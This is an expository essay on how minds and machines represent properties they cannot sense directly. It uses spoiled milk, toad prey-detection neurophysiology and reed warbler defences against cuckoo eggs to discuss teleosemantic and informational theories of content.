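# How minds and machines represent properties they cannot detect: fixed proxies and revisable evidence

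## The problem of representing what no sensor responds to

Many properties that matter to an animal, a person or a machine have no effect of their own on its senses. Examples are being nourishing, being a cuckoo's egg, being water and being true. A creature or machine can respond to such a property only through things that tend to accompany it, such as a colour, a smell or a way of moving. Since the late 1970s philosophers, drawing increasingly on biology and neuroscience, have argued about what it takes for an internal state to represent the property itself and not merely the colour or the smell.

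Someone takes a carton of milk from the fridge and wants to know whether it has gone off, meaning that bacteria have multiplied so far that drinking it would be unpleasant or worse. Being off is the target property, the property whose presence matters to the system, which here is a person. Nothing in the human body responds to it directly. Receptors in the nose respond to some of the molecules that the bacteria release, which is why old milk smells sour, and the eyes can pick out lumps or a printed date. The smell, the lumps and the date are cues, properties that the sensors do respond to and that correlate with the target property. The detector is the mechanism that responds to the cues, made up of the receptors and whatever turns their activity into a reaction. Cues can be misleading. Milk can smell fine and still contain dangerous bacteria, and milk that a cook has mixed with lemon juice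 to imitate buttermilk is sour and lumpy even though it has not gone off.

A property is undetectable for a given system when it affects the system's sensors only through cues that correlate with it. Carbon monoxide, for example, is undetectable for people, who can learn of it only from cues such as a headache or a yellow boiler flame, but not for an alarm containing a cell that reacts with the gas itself.

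Taken strictly, the definition makes almost everything outside the body undetectable. The eye responds to light scattered by the lumps in milk, not to the lumps themselves, and by the same reasoning nobody has ever detected a carton, a dog or a mountain. Even shapes and colours are only correlated with the light that reaches the eye, though the correlation is tighter. Properties therefore differ in how closely they are tied to their cues, with no clean division between detectable and undetectable. Roundness is tied closely, while properties that lie in a thing's chemistry, its history or another animal's mind are tied much more loosely. Recognising spoiled milk is ordinary perception in which the gap between cue and property is large enough to notice.

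### What a theory of content has to explain

Philosophers use "content" to mean what a representation is about. The content determines what would make the representation correct or mistaken. For example, a belief that today is sunny is true if today is sunny and false otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two questions for a theory of content. The first is why a state has any content at all, when most physical states have none. The second is why it has one particular content rather than another, and most of the debate has been about this second question.

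Theories of content tend to fail at explaining error. We can't tell whether an inner state is mistaken without first saying what it is about. Suppose someone pours perfectly good milk down the sink because it smells odd after standing next to a cut onion. The person's inner state misrepresented the milk if it was about spoilage, but it was accurate if it was about an odd smell, in which case wasting the milk was just bad luck.

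Road signs and sentences mean what people take them to mean. Applied to mental states, this explanation leads to a regress, as Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, because taking something to have a meaning is itself a mental state whose content needs explaining. Naturalised semantics is the attempt to stop the regress by explaining content through causes, correlations, functions and learning, without assuming any content at the start.

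Informational semantics is the branch of that project that takes a state's content to depend on what the state reliably correlates with or what reliably causes it. Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* gives the exact definition that the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981: a state R carries information about a condition S when, given certain background conditions, P(S | R) = 1, while P(S) without R is below 1. Hardly anything in nature meets that standard. Worse, the definition makes error impossible, because a state that guarantees its condition can never occur without it. Later theorists, including Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher, replaced the requirement of certainty with comparisons of probability. In Usher's version, R represents S if S makes R more probable than any rival condition does, and R makes S more probable than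 any rival state does.

Teleosemantics starts from biological function instead. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even when it is damaged and secretes none, because on the usual account a function is what past members of the type did that led natural selection, or learning, to keep them. Since a thing can fail to perform its function, functions can help explain how a representation can be wrong. Dretske moved in this direction in 1986, proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan and Papineau look to the state's effects. On Papineau's schema, if a state R prompts some behaviour B, and B has the function of achieving an end E, then R represents the condition under which B will achieve E. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear one particular alarm call, and looking up helps them if there is an eagle about, so the call means "eagle".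 It would mean that even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, just as sperm, Papineau adds, have the function of fertilising eggs although hardly any do.

### Two ways of getting the content wrong

The disjunction problem is the difficulty of explaining why a state caused by A, and sometimes by B, means A rather than "A or B", so that it is mistaken when B causes it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Joan sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. On the crudest causal theory, a belief is about whatever causes it. Since a fox caused Joan's belief, the theory implies that the belief was about cats or small foxes all along and is therefore true.

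Refining the statistics does not obviously help. Artiga and Sebastián consider a predator that avoids honeybees and lives among droneflies, harmless insects that look like them. If the predator's "bee" state occurs in 60 per cent of encounters with either insect, and 40 of every hundred insects it encounters are bees and 60 are droneflies, then in every hundred encounters the state occurs 24 times for a bee and 36 times for a dronefly. The state is therefore a better sign of droneflies than of bees, and if nothing else triggers it, it is a perfect sign of "bee or dronefly". Yet the predator leaves the insect alone, which makes no sense if the state means "harmless food". Artiga and Sebastián object that a theory based on such frequencies makes content depend on the wrong thing, since killing some bees could then change what a predator's state means. Jerry Fodor, who made the problem famous,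 proposed his own solution, the "asymmetric dependence" theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to his 1987 book.

The distality problem is to explain why a state is about a thing in the world and not about the nearer cues that carry information about it. For example, when a dog causes a pattern on the retina and the pattern causes a belief, the belief is about the dog, even though the pattern is part of the same causal chain.

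Some invented figures for the milk show why correlation favours the nearer cause. Suppose a sour smell sets off the "it's off" reaction nine times in ten, the reaction occurs one time in twenty without the smell, and spoiled milk smells sour four times in five. If spoilage affects the person only through the smell, the probability of the reaction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 given spoilage and 0.9 given the smell. As long as the smell makes the reaction likelier, the probability given spoilage can never exceed the probability given the smell, because it is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the smell. In probability terms, the smell "screens off" the spoilage, meaning that once we know whether the smell is present, learning about the bacteria doesn't change the probability of the reaction.

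A theorist can reverse the comparison and ask how probable each candidate is given that the state has occurred. The more distant cause can then win, but "dog or fox" always does at least as well as "dog", so the disjunction problem returns. *Disjunction and Distality*, by Roche and Sober, examines eight theories that fix content by probabilities and causes alone (two of which turn out to be equivalent), along with 240 hybrids. Some can handle disjunction and some can handle distality, but none can handle both, even though a theory passed if just one possible set of probabilities gave the right answer. Roche and Sober do not think this refutes the purely probabilistic approach, since they find one of the three replies they discuss promising, but it is a strong reason to look for something to add to probabilities and causes.

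Artiga and Sebastián recommend appealing to function, since a state may correlate best with something near and still have the function of representing something far away. But much of the problem remains when no sensor responds to the property, for reasons Ryder (2006) gives in *On thinking of kinds*. A kind is a class whose members share many properties for a common underlying reason, as samples of water share liquidity, clarity and the power to dissolve things because of their molecular structure. Suppose that learning or evolution preserved some inner state because it indicated a kind K. The state could indicate K only through K's local signs, so those signs also helped to explain why the state survived. The history therefore gives no reason to say that the state represents K rather than "this sign or that sign or the other". This rival content is a disjunction and is also nearer to the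 senses than K, so both problems arise at once. Ryder reports that Dretske agreed, in correspondence, that kinds were a difficulty for him, as was anything distal.

Sometimes the undetectable property and its rival belong to the same object. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson retells a thought experiment of Peter Schulte's in which certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads, which need potassium, evolve to snap at the red ones. The toad's state could mean "red speck" or "potassium-rich snack". Both properties explain why the snapping evolved, and the redness seems to explain everything that the potassium, which the toad can't detect, explains. Schulte chooses the red speck because it is the more immediate cause. Garson thinks this choice is reasonable but answers a different question, about which property the state attributes to the object rather than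 which object the state is about.

Theorists who appeal to effects can reply that a red insect without potassium doesn't benefit the toad. I find this reply strong for potassium but weaker for kinds.

Drinking from a stream may be worthwhile because the liquid is clear, runny and drinkable, and Ryder notes that a different substance could have all these properties without being water. Bergman observes that the long discussion of such indeterminacy has produced no consensus, and argues for treating it as a real feature of some representations. On this view, there may be no fact about which of the rival contents a simple creature's state has.

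### Fixed proxies and flexible tracking

Systems differ in how they use their cues, which affects how much indeterminacy remains. Dretske's best-known simple case is a bacterium that is harmed by oxygen. Magnets inside its body align it with the Earth's magnetic field, and following the field normally takes it down to water without oxygen. Feser (2010) describes how a bar magnet held nearby misdirects the bacterium. This is a dissociation test, in which an experimenter separates the cue from the target property to see which the system follows. The bacterium follows the magnet, so it is a proxy detector, a mechanism whose response depends on a fixed cue or set of cues standing in for the target property.

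The test shows what the behaviour follows, but it doesn't settle what is being represented. Philosophers can still disagree about whether the stray bacterium misrepresents where the safe water is or correctly represents the direction of the field. People fall for good fakes too, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts about the real thing. The response to failure is often more revealing. The bacterium will follow the next bar magnet in the same way, whereas someone with a heavy cold stops trusting their nose and checks the date on the carton.

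In flexible tracking, a system follows a target property through several cues, which it can reweigh, add or drop as the evidence changes. Some writers draw a similar distinction between "hard" and "soft" detectors. Dretske saw in 1986 that flexible tracking might help explain what a state represents. As Garson reconstructs the argument, an organism with only one way of detecting something has no clear capacity for misrepresentation. But suppose a kangaroo rat can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either cue produces the same inner state. That state is about the snake, which the two cues have in common, rather than about the visual pattern or the sound, since either cue can produce it without the other.

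A sceptic will say that the rat's state means "this pattern or that sound". Dretske answered that if the rat can learn to treat a smell as a further sign of rattlesnakes, the list of cues is open-ended, and no finite list gives a content that stays the same over the animal's life. The sceptic can reply that the content changes whenever the list does. Garson argues that the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever cues the animal learns to use, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to a particular list. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, is not persuaded that the appeal to learning makes error possible. But if the rat adds any smell that happens to accompany a rattling noise, it may only be collecting correlates of the noise, which the example doesn't address. The argument is much stronger if something can correct the list, so that a cue that keeps turning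 up without a snake loses its influence.

Four questions bring out these differences in any particular system, whether it is a frog, a child or an image classifier.

1. Which cues does the system use? The answer does not by itself give the content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes what a concept refers to from the information a thinker uses in applying it, and people can be badly wrong in the information, as when someone thinks that arthritis occurs in muscles, and still be thinking about arthritis. But without the list of cues nobody can design a dissociation test.

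2. What does the system do when cue and target property separate? It may follow the cue, follow the property by means of some other cue, or hesitate. A success counts for little until the experimenter has ruled out a further cue that stayed with the property throughout.

3. Can it add, drop or reweigh cues, and on what evidence? Evolution can replace one fixed cue with another over many generations, and the individual animal is no more flexible for it. A person who learns that the fridge was off overnight will distrust milk that smells fine.

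4. How many different uses does the resulting state serve? Papineau discusses an imaginary species, the kimu, which Paul Pietroski invented as an objection to teleosemantics. A mutation makes some kimu approach anything red. They climb hills to see the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt at dawn and climb badly. If the state does nothing else, Papineau sees little wrong with reading it as "no snorf here". If it also helps the kimu to find apples and avoid blood, the condition on which all those successes depend is redness. More uses do not automatically favour the hidden property, then; they favour whatever the uses jointly require. The thought that the milk is off leads someone to pour it away, warn a flatmate and check the fridge's thermostat, and a harmless sour smell would justify none of these.

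## The frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving

Frogs and toads hunt mainly by sight. Whether a thing is food depends on what it does in the gut, but the eye can respond only to its size, shape, contrast and movement. The frog's visual system therefore cannot detect that an insect is food, and has to rely on how it looks and moves. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reported that a frog will leap at a scrap of dangling meat or almost any other small moving object, and will starve when surrounded by food that keeps still. Philosophers have argued about this animal for decades, partly because either the cue or food can so easily occur without the other, and partly because physiologists know a good deal about the neural wiring involved.

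### From the retina to the snap

Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the leopard frog's optic nerve, each of which carries the output of one cell in the retina. As they recorded, they used magnets to move objects around the inside of a grey metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. Earlier physiologists had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light, but Lettvin's group also tried things that a frog would eat or flee from. They found four main types of fibre. Three responded to sharp edges, moving edges and dimming respectively. This section is about the fourth type, which they called "net convexity detectors".

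Such a fibre fires when a dark object no more than about 3 degrees of visual angle across moves into its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. A tenth of a second of darkness stops the firing, which does not resume when the light returns. The straight edge of a large object has no effect. When the patch was about 7 degrees wide, an 8-degree square produced no response if it entered edge first but a good one if it entered corner first. Jerky movement worked better than smooth movement, and objects paler than their background had almost no effect.

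The experimenters also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, but the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together. The fibre's response therefore depends on a small object moving relative to its surroundings, and in a pond such an object is usually an animal.

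These cells don't fully account for what the animal tries to eat. Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German biologist who began working on the common toad in the early 1960s, measured the behaviour first and then looked for cells that matched it. *Question of Prey Feature Detectors* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) analysed experiments in which a black shape moved past a toad at a constant speed, 70 millimetres from its eyes, against a white background. The experimenters counted how many times a minute the toad turned towards the shape, because turning is the first step in catching prey, before the approach and the snap.

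The basic shape was a 2.5-millimetre square. The experimenters made it two, four, eight or ten times as long, either along its direction of travel, which they called a "worm", or across it, which they called an "antiworm". A horizontal stripe is therefore a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down. The longest worm and the longest antiworm were the same stripe turned through 90 degrees. Across 20 toads, antiworms attracted fewer turns the longer they were, whereas extra length along the direction of travel, within limits, marked the stripe as prey. To compare the two, the experimenters used the index D = (W − A) / (W + A), where W and A are the average responses to a stripe moving as a worm and as an antiworm. A hypothetical toad that turned 30 times towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm would score 0.5, and one that turned only towards the worm would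 score 1.

Ewert and colleagues then compared the toads' behaviour with the firing of six classes of nerve cell in paralysed toads. All six classes matched the behaviour well for worms, with correlations of 0.9, but they differed for antiworms. T5(2), a class in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eye, had a correlation of 0.9. The best class in the retina had a correlation of 0.8, and a class in the pretectal thalamus, next to the tectum, had one of only 0.2. Each curve was based on just five stimulus sizes, so the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 is weak evidence by itself.

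Ewert describes better evidence, from toads that could move freely, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. When a worm-like stripe entered a T5(2) cell's patch of the visual field, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned shortly after the peak. When the same stripe moved as an antiworm, the cell fired one or two impulses and the toad froze. Schürg-Pfeiffer likewise found that prey-like objects activated these cells best, in *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells makes a toad orient or snap even when nothing is in front of it.

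The preference for worms seems to come from a balance between excitation and inhibition of the T5(2) cells. Signals from within the tectum excite these cells, and signals from the pretectal thalamus inhibit them. Pretectal cells respond mainly to large objects and to length across the direction of travel. A worm produces plenty of excitation and little inhibition, while an antiworm produces a lot of both. When Ewert's group destroyed the pretectal region, the toads treated every moving object as prey and no longer fled from anything.

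Ewert prefers to call these cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors", since beetles, woodlice and millipedes fit the pattern as well as worms do. But the name doesn't settle what the cells represent, because Ewert defines prey by what toads turn towards in the experiment, which includes cardboard.

### Dark spot or dinner

Philosophers usually simplify all this to a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, whether a fly or a pellet an experimenter has thrown. They disagree about whether the frog's inner state is mistaken when the thing is a pellet.

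Karen Neander, a philosopher who drew heavily on the toad experiments, answered by looking at the mechanism that produces the state. On her view, a sensory state represents what that mechanism has the function of responding to. A mechanism can have the function of responding to a property only if that property can cause it to respond. The beetle's size, shape and motion cause the toad's cells to fire, but its nutritional value does not. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, or more exactly something with the proportions and motion of Ewert's worm.

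This fits the way physiologists explain how toads see. It also leaves room for error, since a toad with a damaged pretectal region responds to antiworms, which a healthy toad's cells do not have the function of responding to. The account has more difficulty with a healthy toad that eats a pellet. It implies that the toad saw the pellet correctly, yet something has clearly gone wrong, because toads that detected small, dark, moving things but never found food would have starved. Neander can reply that the toad was unlucky even though its vision worked, and that an account of vision need not treat every wasted snap as a visual mistake. She also has to explain why the state is about the object and not the image on the retina, which is known as the distality problem. The physiology helps a little here, since the tectal cells of a freely moving toad respond to an object's real size, while its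 retinal cells respond to the size of the image. Some philosophers offer this kind of constancy as an answer to the problem.

Millikan starts instead with the mechanisms that use the state. *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (Mann and Pain, 2021) describes her theory in terms of a sender and a receiver that evolved together, with a signal passing between them. In the frog, the sender is the visual system and the receiver is the machinery for snapping and swallowing. The signal represents whatever condition is needed in the simplest explanation of how the receiver did its job in the past. That job is to get food into the stomach, and the receiver succeeded when there was food where the tongue went. The fly's darkness did not make it nourishing. So the signal means that there is frog food at that place, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

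Millikan's account also rules out the pattern of light on the retina, because light doesn't feed the frog. The light helped cause the signal, but Millikan takes the signal as given and asks what else the receiver needed. Her account has more trouble choosing among the insect's own properties. Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that an explanation of past success might mention that the insect was nutritious, wasn't poisonous, was small enough to catch, or was a fly. Millikan can set aside background conditions such as gravity, and perhaps also the absence of poison, but Artiga doubts that the rules of good causal explanation will reduce the list to one item.

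Fodor thought that natural selection could not decide even between the dark spot and the dinner. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things within reach were nearly always food.
2. A mechanism for catching small dark moving things would therefore have caught the same meals as a mechanism for catching food.
3. An explanation by natural selection remains true if we replace one description of what the frogs caught with another description that fits the same things.
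4. The content of a state does not survive that replacement, because "food" and "small dark moving thing" give different verdicts on a pellet.
5. So the history of selection cannot determine which of the two the state represents.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin later used the point about replacing descriptions to argue that simple minds have no content at all. Mann and Pain reply on Millikan's behalf that a representation must be capable of being true or false but need not present its object under a particular description. This is a good answer when two descriptions pick out a single thing, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both pick out Venus. It helps less with the frog, because being food and being small, dark and moving are different properties, and whether the frog's state is true of a pellet depends on which one it represents.

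A more direct reply is to reject the third premise. Elliott Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls by letting the smallest fall through its holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. In the same way, snapping kept frogs alive because flies are nourishing, and it would have done so even if flies had been pale. So selection does distinguish between the two properties. But darkness was also a cause, at an earlier stage, since it set off the cells that set off the snap. Artiga agrees that Sober's distinction does not solve the problem. Part of Fodor's argument therefore survives, because selection provides two true causal explanations, one of what triggered the state and one of why responding to it helped the frog survive, and doesn't determine which of them fixes content.

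Fodor sometimes asked instead why the state should mean "fly" rather than "fly or pellet". This version of his objection is weaker because there were no pellets in the frog's evolutionary past, so adding "or pellet" covers no more of what the frog's ancestors encountered than adding "or flying pig" would. Artiga follows the philosopher Kim Sterelny in treating such artificial properties as a general puzzle rather than a special problem for theories of content.

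### Artiga's way out

Artiga tries to resolve the choice between the rival properties by asking how they are related. He starts with Millikan's list of every property of the insect that helped the receiver succeed, and adds the rule that the state represents whichever property on the list best explains why the others occur together. One test is to count how many of the others each property explains. Cystic fibrosis, for example, explains both inflamed lungs and infertility, but neither of them explains cystic fibrosis.

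Artiga's main example is the dragonfly, which has cells that fire at small moving targets and guide it to its prey in about 95 per cent of attempts. If a dragonfly ate only mosquitoes, being a mosquito would explain why its prey is small, has wings and is nutritious, whereas being small would not explain the wings or the nutrition. Artiga concludes that the cells' firing represents a mosquito. By the same reasoning, honeybees that collect water to cool the hive represent water, not just something wet that evaporates, and a toad that snaps at a scrap of cardboard misrepresents it as a fly.

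Artiga holds that facts about which properties occur together in an insect determine what a toad's brain state means, because we attribute content in order to explain behaviour. The toad picks out moving shadows, catches small things with its tongue and digests them, and the content "fly" explains all three. Someone who shares Neander's interest in vision could accept that this explains why toads do well but deny that it explains how they see.

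The toad's diet creates a further difficulty. Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and Artiga accepts that their state then means "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on for everything they eat, which is roughly "bug". Toads eat a wider mix of animals. Caterpillars, beetles, woodlice, millipedes and earthworms all fit the pattern Ewert measured, and no single species or family explains why their useful properties go together. For a real toad, Artiga's rule excludes "dark spot" and the bare "something nutritious", but it leaves a long list of kinds of animal joined by "or". This is an improvement on "fly or pellet", because cardboard isn't on the list, so snapping at it still counts as a mistake.

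### How rigid is the toad?

So far the frog resembles the bacterium that follows a bar magnet, but toads eventually stop being fooled.

In *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, Wang and Ewert (1992) report experiments in which a cardboard dummy repeatedly circled a toad. They used only toads that turned towards a good dummy 20 to 40 times in the first minute. The toads turned less and less often, and Wang and Ewert counted a toad as habituated once it turned fewer than three times in a minute. A motor then replaced the dummy with a different one while both were out of sight. An experiment usually lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

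Only some replacements revived the response. Ten toads that had stopped responding to a white triangle pointing left also ignored its mirror image. Ten others, tested in the opposite order, stopped responding to the triangle pointing right but started turning again when the left-pointing one appeared. Novelty alone can't explain the result, since the second triangle was new to both groups. Earlier work with eight black dummies also found that some could revive the response after a toad had stopped responding to another, but not the reverse, even though all eight were about equally good at attracting a fresh toad. With black triangles, though, toads preferred the one pointing right. Toads can evidently see differences that have little effect on whether they first treat something as prey.

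Toads stop responding to a cardboard dummy that keeps moving in the same place, and they do the same with real prey. They respond again when the same dummy or prey appears somewhere else. Repetition in one place is therefore enough to cause habituation, whether or not the object is edible, so habituation to a dummy doesn't show that the toad has learned that cardboard isn't food.

Experience with food has a different effect. Hand-feeding weakens a toad's preference for worms over antiworms, according to Ewert. The preference returned when his group inactivated a forebrain region that corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus. Mesich et al. (2022) trained fire-bellied toads to strike at a cricket on a computer screen, delivering real prey after every five attempts, so the inedible picture was a reliable sign of food. They then withheld the prey and tested what would bring the response back.

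Stinging prey provides the clearest case of learning from a bad result. In an experiment with hive bees, 34 common toads that had fasted for a week were offered bees twice a day for seven days and given nothing else to eat. They ate 45 bees on the first day and 41 on the second, then 18, 10, 8, 3 and finally none. At least ten of the toads refused all bees after accepting them on a single occasion. These quick refusals suggest that the toads had learned something about bees. A general loss of appetite could also explain the falling daily totals, but it would be surprising in hungry animals. Toads don't respond to every stinging insect in the same way. Mergler and Gall (2020), in *Has the indestructible insect met its match?*, offered velvet ants, which are wasps with a hard shell and a painful sting, to two species of toad. Some toads avoided them, some ate them, and some swallowed them and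 then brought them up.

A stung toad has learned that one sort of small moving thing is not worth catching. It has not simply become better at recognising food, because bees are food and the toads had been eating them. If the receiver needs a harmless meal, Millikan can say that the toad's state now fits that need more closely. Neander can say that the state still represents a small moving thing and that the toad now responds to it differently. Recordings from T5(2) cells in toads that refuse bees would help to decide between these accounts. If the cells still fired strongly at a bee, the learning would have to act later in the pathway to the muscles. But learning may affect the detector itself, since Ewert found that the cells respond only weakly to a worm when a toad is not ready to hunt, and he suspects that hand-feeding changes the inhibition that reaches them.

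The snap also varies more than in the philosophers' version. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) point out that frogs, like most vertebrates, adjust their feeding movements to the type of prey, although earlier researchers had described those movements as stereotyped.

### A proxy detector in an animal that can learn

Only a few cues start a hunt: movement against the background, size, contrast, and length along the direction of travel compared with length across it. Young toads use them straight after metamorphosis, before any practice at catching prey. When experimenters separate these cues from food, an inexperienced animal follows the cues, striking at cardboard and ignoring a motionless meal. A toad snaps at the front end of a black stripe on a white background, which is a good way to catch a worm, but at the back end of a white stripe on a black background, where it usually misses.

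The bees make it harder to say whether the toad can revise its cues. A toad can learn to leave certain targets alone, and hand-feeding can make it less particular about what it will pursue. The bacterium shows nothing like this, but these changes mostly adjust when the toad acts on the old cues. None of these experiments shows a toad gathering new signs of food and weighing them against the old ones, as people do when they suspect milk has gone off. The original preference also returned after the forebrain operation, which suggests that training had overlaid the built-in mechanism without replacing it. The prey-catching mechanism is best described as a proxy detector, with some capacity for learning in the rest of the animal.

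The state it produces has a narrow range of uses. Turning, approaching and snapping are all steps towards eating, and the T5(2) cells send their fibres to the centres that control the jaw and tongue. By Papineau's test of what all the uses of a state jointly require, this favours "food here", as Millikan holds. But a toad that regurgitates a velvet ant had to swallow it to find out that it was a bad meal, so Neander's reading still better describes what the cells can tell apart.

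## A warbler deciding whether an egg is its own

A reed warbler that misjudges an egg can lose a whole brood, whereas a toad that snaps at cardboard wastes only a little effort. Reed warblers are small brown birds that nest in reedbeds, and common cuckoos sometimes lay in their nests. A female cuckoo lays one egg and usually removes one of the warblers' own, in a visit that can take only ten seconds. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick throws the other eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the warblers feed it.

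An egg is a cuckoo's egg because a cuckoo laid it, and a warbler cannot sense that past event. The bird has to rely on how the egg looks and on what has been happening near the nest, and both can mislead it. Cuckoos that specialise in reed warblers lay greenish, speckled eggs much like the warblers' own, which also vary within a clutch. Adult cuckoos are secretive and look like hawks.

### Model eggs and stuffed cuckoos

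Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke, zoologists at Cambridge, began testing reed warblers at Wicken Fen in 1985 by putting model eggs in their nests. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, compared those results with repeats of the experiment in 1997 and 2012. The experimenters painted resin models, the size and weight of a real cuckoo's egg, to match the eggs of different races of cuckoo. Some were plain pale blue, or pale grey with a few brown spots, and looked quite unlike a warbler's egg. Others, which biologists call "mimetic", were pale green with dense green spots and matched a warbler's egg fairly well.

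The experimenters put one model egg in each nest, mostly on the day the female laid her fourth egg, which is usually her last. They then checked the nest every other day. They counted the model as rejected if it disappeared or the pair deserted the clutch, and as accepted if the pair was still incubating it six days after the clutch was complete.

In 1985 and 1986 the warblers rejected 31 of the 42 model eggs that looked unlike their own, but only 1 of the 25 that mimicked them. At 23 other nests, the experimenters showed the pair a stuffed cuckoo for five minutes before adding a mimetic egg, and the warblers rejected 9. Seeing a cuckoo therefore raised the rejection rate from 4 per cent to 39 per cent for eggs painted the same way. A mechanism that responded only to the egg's appearance would not have produced this difference.

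Cuckoos became scarce over the next three decades, parasitising 24 per cent of the reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in 1985 and 1 per cent in 2012. The warblers' rejection of the unlike models fell from 74 per cent to 25 per cent in 1997 and 19 per cent in 2012, though the paper's abstract gives lower figures for the same decline, from 61 to 11 per cent. Showing the warblers a cuckoo also stopped making a difference. In 1997 they rejected 5 of 30 mimetic eggs after seeing a stuffed cuckoo and 6 of 39 without seeing one. In 2012, when the experimenters used a wooden model instead, the figures were 1 of 14 and 3 of 26. About as many pairs as before attacked a stuffed jay, a nest predator, so the warblers had not become more placid in general.

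Thorogood and Davies think it unlikely that natural selection caused the decline by favouring birds that accept odd eggs, which would not have required any individual warbler to be flexible. Calculations from a genetic model had already suggested that the fall up to 1997 was too fast for genetic change alone, and the change over three decades was no larger than the variation among birds within one year. Individual warblers also become more likely to mob cuckoos (call at and attack them) after watching their neighbours do it. The evidence for flexibility about eggs is less direct. Across all years, pairs were more likely to reject an egg unlike their own if parasitism was common when they were laying, but within 1985 and 1986 alone the relationship was not statistically significant.

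In *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* (Lindholm, 1999), the zoologist Anna Lindholm describes moving 35 birds from Wicken Fen to Llangorse Lake, a Welsh site without cuckoos in the reeds, to see whether they would become as tolerant as the local birds. She found only two of their nests, and although both pairs accepted a model egg, two nests are too few to be conclusive. Young reed warblers settle nearly 50 kilometres from where they hatched, on average, which should keep British populations genetically mixed and is better evidence against a genetic explanation.

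### When it pays to throw an egg out

Rejecting every doubtful egg would be a bad policy. In 1985 and 1986, the warblers also lost at least one of their own eggs in 8 of the 17 ejections that the experimenters could assess. Davies points out in *Neighborhood watch and more* (2016), a news release about the research, that most reed warblers have only one or two summers to breed.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, gives the best policy for a single suspect egg. Let p be the chance of parasitism, meaning here the chance that a cuckoo laid this egg, before the warbler takes its appearance into account. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the appearance: the probability that a cuckoo's egg would look like this, divided by the probability that one of the warbler's own eggs would. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the egg is a cuckoo's are L × p/(1 − p). Rejecting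 it is the better bet when those odds are greater than the cost of rejecting one's own egg divided by the cost of accepting a cuckoo's. Rearranging gives the rule:

Reject when L > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of rejecting one's own egg / cost of accepting a cuckoo's).

Seeing a cuckoo can change what the warbler should do with an egg, as some invented figures show. Suppose that rejecting its own egg loses the warbler roughly one chick and keeping a cuckoo's egg loses it a brood of four, a ratio of 1/4. Suppose also that an egg looks slightly odd, with L = 2. If p is 0.05, the threshold is 19 × 1/4 = 4.75, so the warbler should keep the egg. If it then sees a cuckoo at the nest and p rises to 0.3, the threshold falls to about 2.33 × 1/4 = 0.58, and the warbler should reject the same egg. The probability that the egg is a cuckoo's has risen from about 10 per cent to 46 per cent. The egg is still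 slightly more likely to be the warbler's own, but wrongly keeping it would do about four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

Lindholm used a related calculation to work out how accurate a warbler must be before trying to reject eggs pays at all. She assumed a clutch of four, a 19 per cent chance of rejecting a mimetic cuckoo's egg, and an average of 0.3 of the bird's own eggs broken in doing so. Let e be the probability that a warbler with no cuckoo's egg in its nest mistakenly throws out one of its own. The bird breaks even when

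e = p × 0.19 × (4 − 1 − 0.3) / (1 − p).

When cuckoos parasitise 1 per cent of nests, a warbler that makes this mistake more than about once in 190 clutches (e = 0.0052) would do better to accept every egg. At the 24 per cent that Davies and Brooke found in 1985, it could make the mistake in up to about 16 per cent of clutches and still do better by rejecting eggs. The decline in rejection at Wicken Fen is in the predicted direction.

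A warbler could behave in much the same way without doing arithmetic, simply by becoming fussier about eggs when cuckoos are around.

### What the neighbours add

If a warbler adjusts to the local risk, it needs a way to gauge it. Watching for cuckoos takes time, and when cuckoos are rare, a pair may never see one. Neighbours' alarm calls could help. Thorogood and Davies (2016), in *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, tested this in 2013 and 2014, when cuckoos parasitised about 5 per cent of the nests at Wicken Fen.

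The experimenters used balsa-wood models of a cuckoo and of a green parrot, which served as a harmless intruder. Each of 82 pairs saw one model at its own nest and one on a neighbour's territory less than 40 metres away, at least two hours apart. A loudspeaker beside the neighbour's model played the calls of reed warblers mobbing an intruder, which attracted the pair. The experimenters used all four combinations of cuckoo and parrot. After showing a pair the model at its own nest, they drew forty small brown spots on one of its eggs with a felt-tip pen, and they returned three days later.

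Fourteen pairs rejected an egg. The rejection rate was higher only among pairs that had encountered a cuckoo both at their own nest and at a neighbor's. The calls alone can't explain this result, because the loudspeaker played the same kind of calls beside the parrot.

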